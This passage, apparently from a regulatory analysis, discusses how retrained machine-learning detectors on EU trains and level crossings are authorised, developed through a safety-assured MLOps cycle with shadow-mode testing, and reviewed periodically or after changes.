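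UNIFE proposes a "universal assessment" for suppliers whose model runs on several types of train, so that authorities do not evaluate the same solution again for each type. Similarly, the European Union Agency for Railways is developing a reusable set of documents for standard retrofits. The examples are couplers, radio and train control, but a retrained model with the same interface on every train would be a natural candidate.

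### Changes to a fixed installation

If the retrained model monitors a level crossing, Directive (EU) 2016/797 applies directly. For a renewal or an upgrade, the applicant sends the national safety authority a file describing the project. The authority tells the applicant within a month whether the file is complete, and then decides whether the installation needs a new authorisation. The criteria again include whether the project could adversely affect the overall safety level.

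The authority therefore makes the choice that the company makes for a vehicle. But the Directive defines renewal and upgrading as major work, and it is unclear whether new parameters for an existing detector count as major. An infrastructure manager might decide that they do not, and would then never send the file to the authority. Retraining can change a detector considerably, so it would be sensible to ask the authority first.

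### A development cycle for frequent retraining

Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues expect builders to update learned models throughout the life of a train in response to anomalies in operation, changes in the surroundings, and new legal requirements such as additional test cases (*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, 2023). Railway companies currently update safety software only every few months or years, because each reassessment takes so long.

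Their proposal, from the safe.trAIn project, adapts MLOps, the practice by which internet companies develop, release and monitor learned models in one continuous cycle. The safe version connects it with the engineering of the train and with the safety case. Each pass goes through the following steps:

1. Engineers collect data from trains in service and look for situations that the developers had not considered.
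2. They check and label the new data, retrain the model and test it on its own.
3. They test it together with the rest of the software in simulation, and then on the real hardware.
4. The new model runs on a train in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but does not control anything.
5. It controls the train in field tests.
6. The results go into the safety case, and an independent assessor examines it before release.

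The safety case is a linked model instead of a fixed document, so a new test result can replace the old one at the right place in the argument.

Shadow mode measures false alarms much better than missed obstacles. In three months, the example fleet runs for 125,000 hours, enough to measure a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours quite accurately. But it meets only about 12 obstacles in that time, too few to show much about whether the new model misses fewer of them. Shadow mode also requires an onboard computer with enough capacity to run both models without delaying the one in control.

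The 2023 proposal is an outline without results from a working system. Zeller and colleagues leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system, and how a team could deliver complete documents at the end of every cycle. They also doubt that anyone can automate the safety analysis without experts.

However good its development cycle, a builder has to wait for the authority whenever a retraining falls into category (d). CER (2026), which represents railway companies and infrastructure managers, wants vehicle authorisation to take no more than five months. At that pace, a builder that waited for each decision before starting the next application could release about two models a year. That is probably adequate for new gantries, which infrastructure managers plan well in advance. It is too slow for a newly discovered dangerous weakness, so the operator has to restrict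 the trains until the new model is ready.

### Review at fixed intervals or after a change

EPSF asks whether the perception subsystem's certification needs a periodic review, or whether the usual procedure for changes is enough.

The procedure for changes focuses effort on what is different, and it applies before the change takes effect. However, its four categories cover only changes to the vehicle, so none applies when a new gantry appears beside the line. The infrastructure manager has to assess the risk of its own change, but it can consider camera-equipped trains only if it knows which ones read its signals. The operator should therefore arrange to receive advance notice of new signals, and the safety case should name this as an exported constraint. Gradual changes, such as an ageing lens or growing vegetation, have no date on which anyone would start the procedure.

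A periodic review can find gradual changes, but it finds them late. With yearly reviews, a problem that begins at a random time goes undiscovered for six months on average. The example fleet would meet 25 obstacles in that time, so if the miss probability rose from 1% to 5%, it would miss about one more obstacle. More frequent reviews would shorten the delay, but each one costs money. A review that only checks documents would not find the problem.

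Reviews triggered by changes work better when combined with yearly tests. A review should start when the sensors, software or signals change, or when continuous monitoring shows a drop in the distance at which trains first report known signals. A yearly test with new encounters would cover problems that neither trigger reveals, above all a growing number of missed people. The 59-encounter check suggested for new installations would probably be large enough to expose a serious decline. The operator should choose encounters that reflect what has changed around the railway since the last test, such as new clothing, vehicles and building sites, because repeating the original scenes would mainly confirm that the frozen model is still the same.
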